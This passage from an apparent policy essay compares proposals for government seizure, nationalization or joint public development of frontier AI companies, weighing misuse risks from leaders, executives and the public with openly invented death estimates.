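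Ackerman had described how a takeover could work a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The Defense Production Act lets a president make the government a priority customer for goods that national security requires, but it does not clearly allow seizure. The Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from taking over the steel mills in 1952, and Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse the following year. Ackerman suggests waiting until the companies need rescuing and then using contracts at rates close to confiscation, while the military takes operational control of the data centres. He hopes this could lead to converting the surveillance industry to peaceful uses. Until then, the armed forces would control the computers that run the models, so the risk of misuse by a country's leaders would rise while the risk from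 executives fell.

Forethought has also published an argument for government leadership in one extreme case. *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it effectively governed the world, a government-led project would be better than a private one, because a company's AI would answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. A project led by a group of democracies would be better still, since the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. The note does not claim that such a project would be desirable after weighing other considerations, so it is compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's view.

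The note also explains that the extreme case is less likely with a private company because its own government can watch it and take control if it becomes too powerful. No one inside the country can do that to a government project. An executive therefore poses less risk than their technical advantage alone would suggest, as long as officials notice in time.

### Public ownership with public access

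Other advocates of public ownership want everyone to be able to keep using the models. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water or electricity.

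This plan would not remove any of the 1,000 deaths expected from misuse by the public, because it would not restrict access. The added risk from leaders would depend on whether they kept a stronger version for themselves. Public ownership would at least give them the opportunity, and Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to stop them. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) doubts that ownership is what matters, because it sees AI as a tool designed to concentrate power and cheapen labour whoever owns it.

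Hadshar and Davidson describe a compromise in which a single project would only train and test the models. It would have to share versions close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. For a rough comparison using the invented numbers, suppose that sharing cut the leaders' added chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 but prevented no public misuse. Leaders and insiders would each add 100 expected deaths a year, for a total of 200. That is fewer than the 500 that a closed government lab would add, but worse than leaving development with private companies. Such a project would therefore need another benefit to justify it, such as better protection against theft or a slower race.
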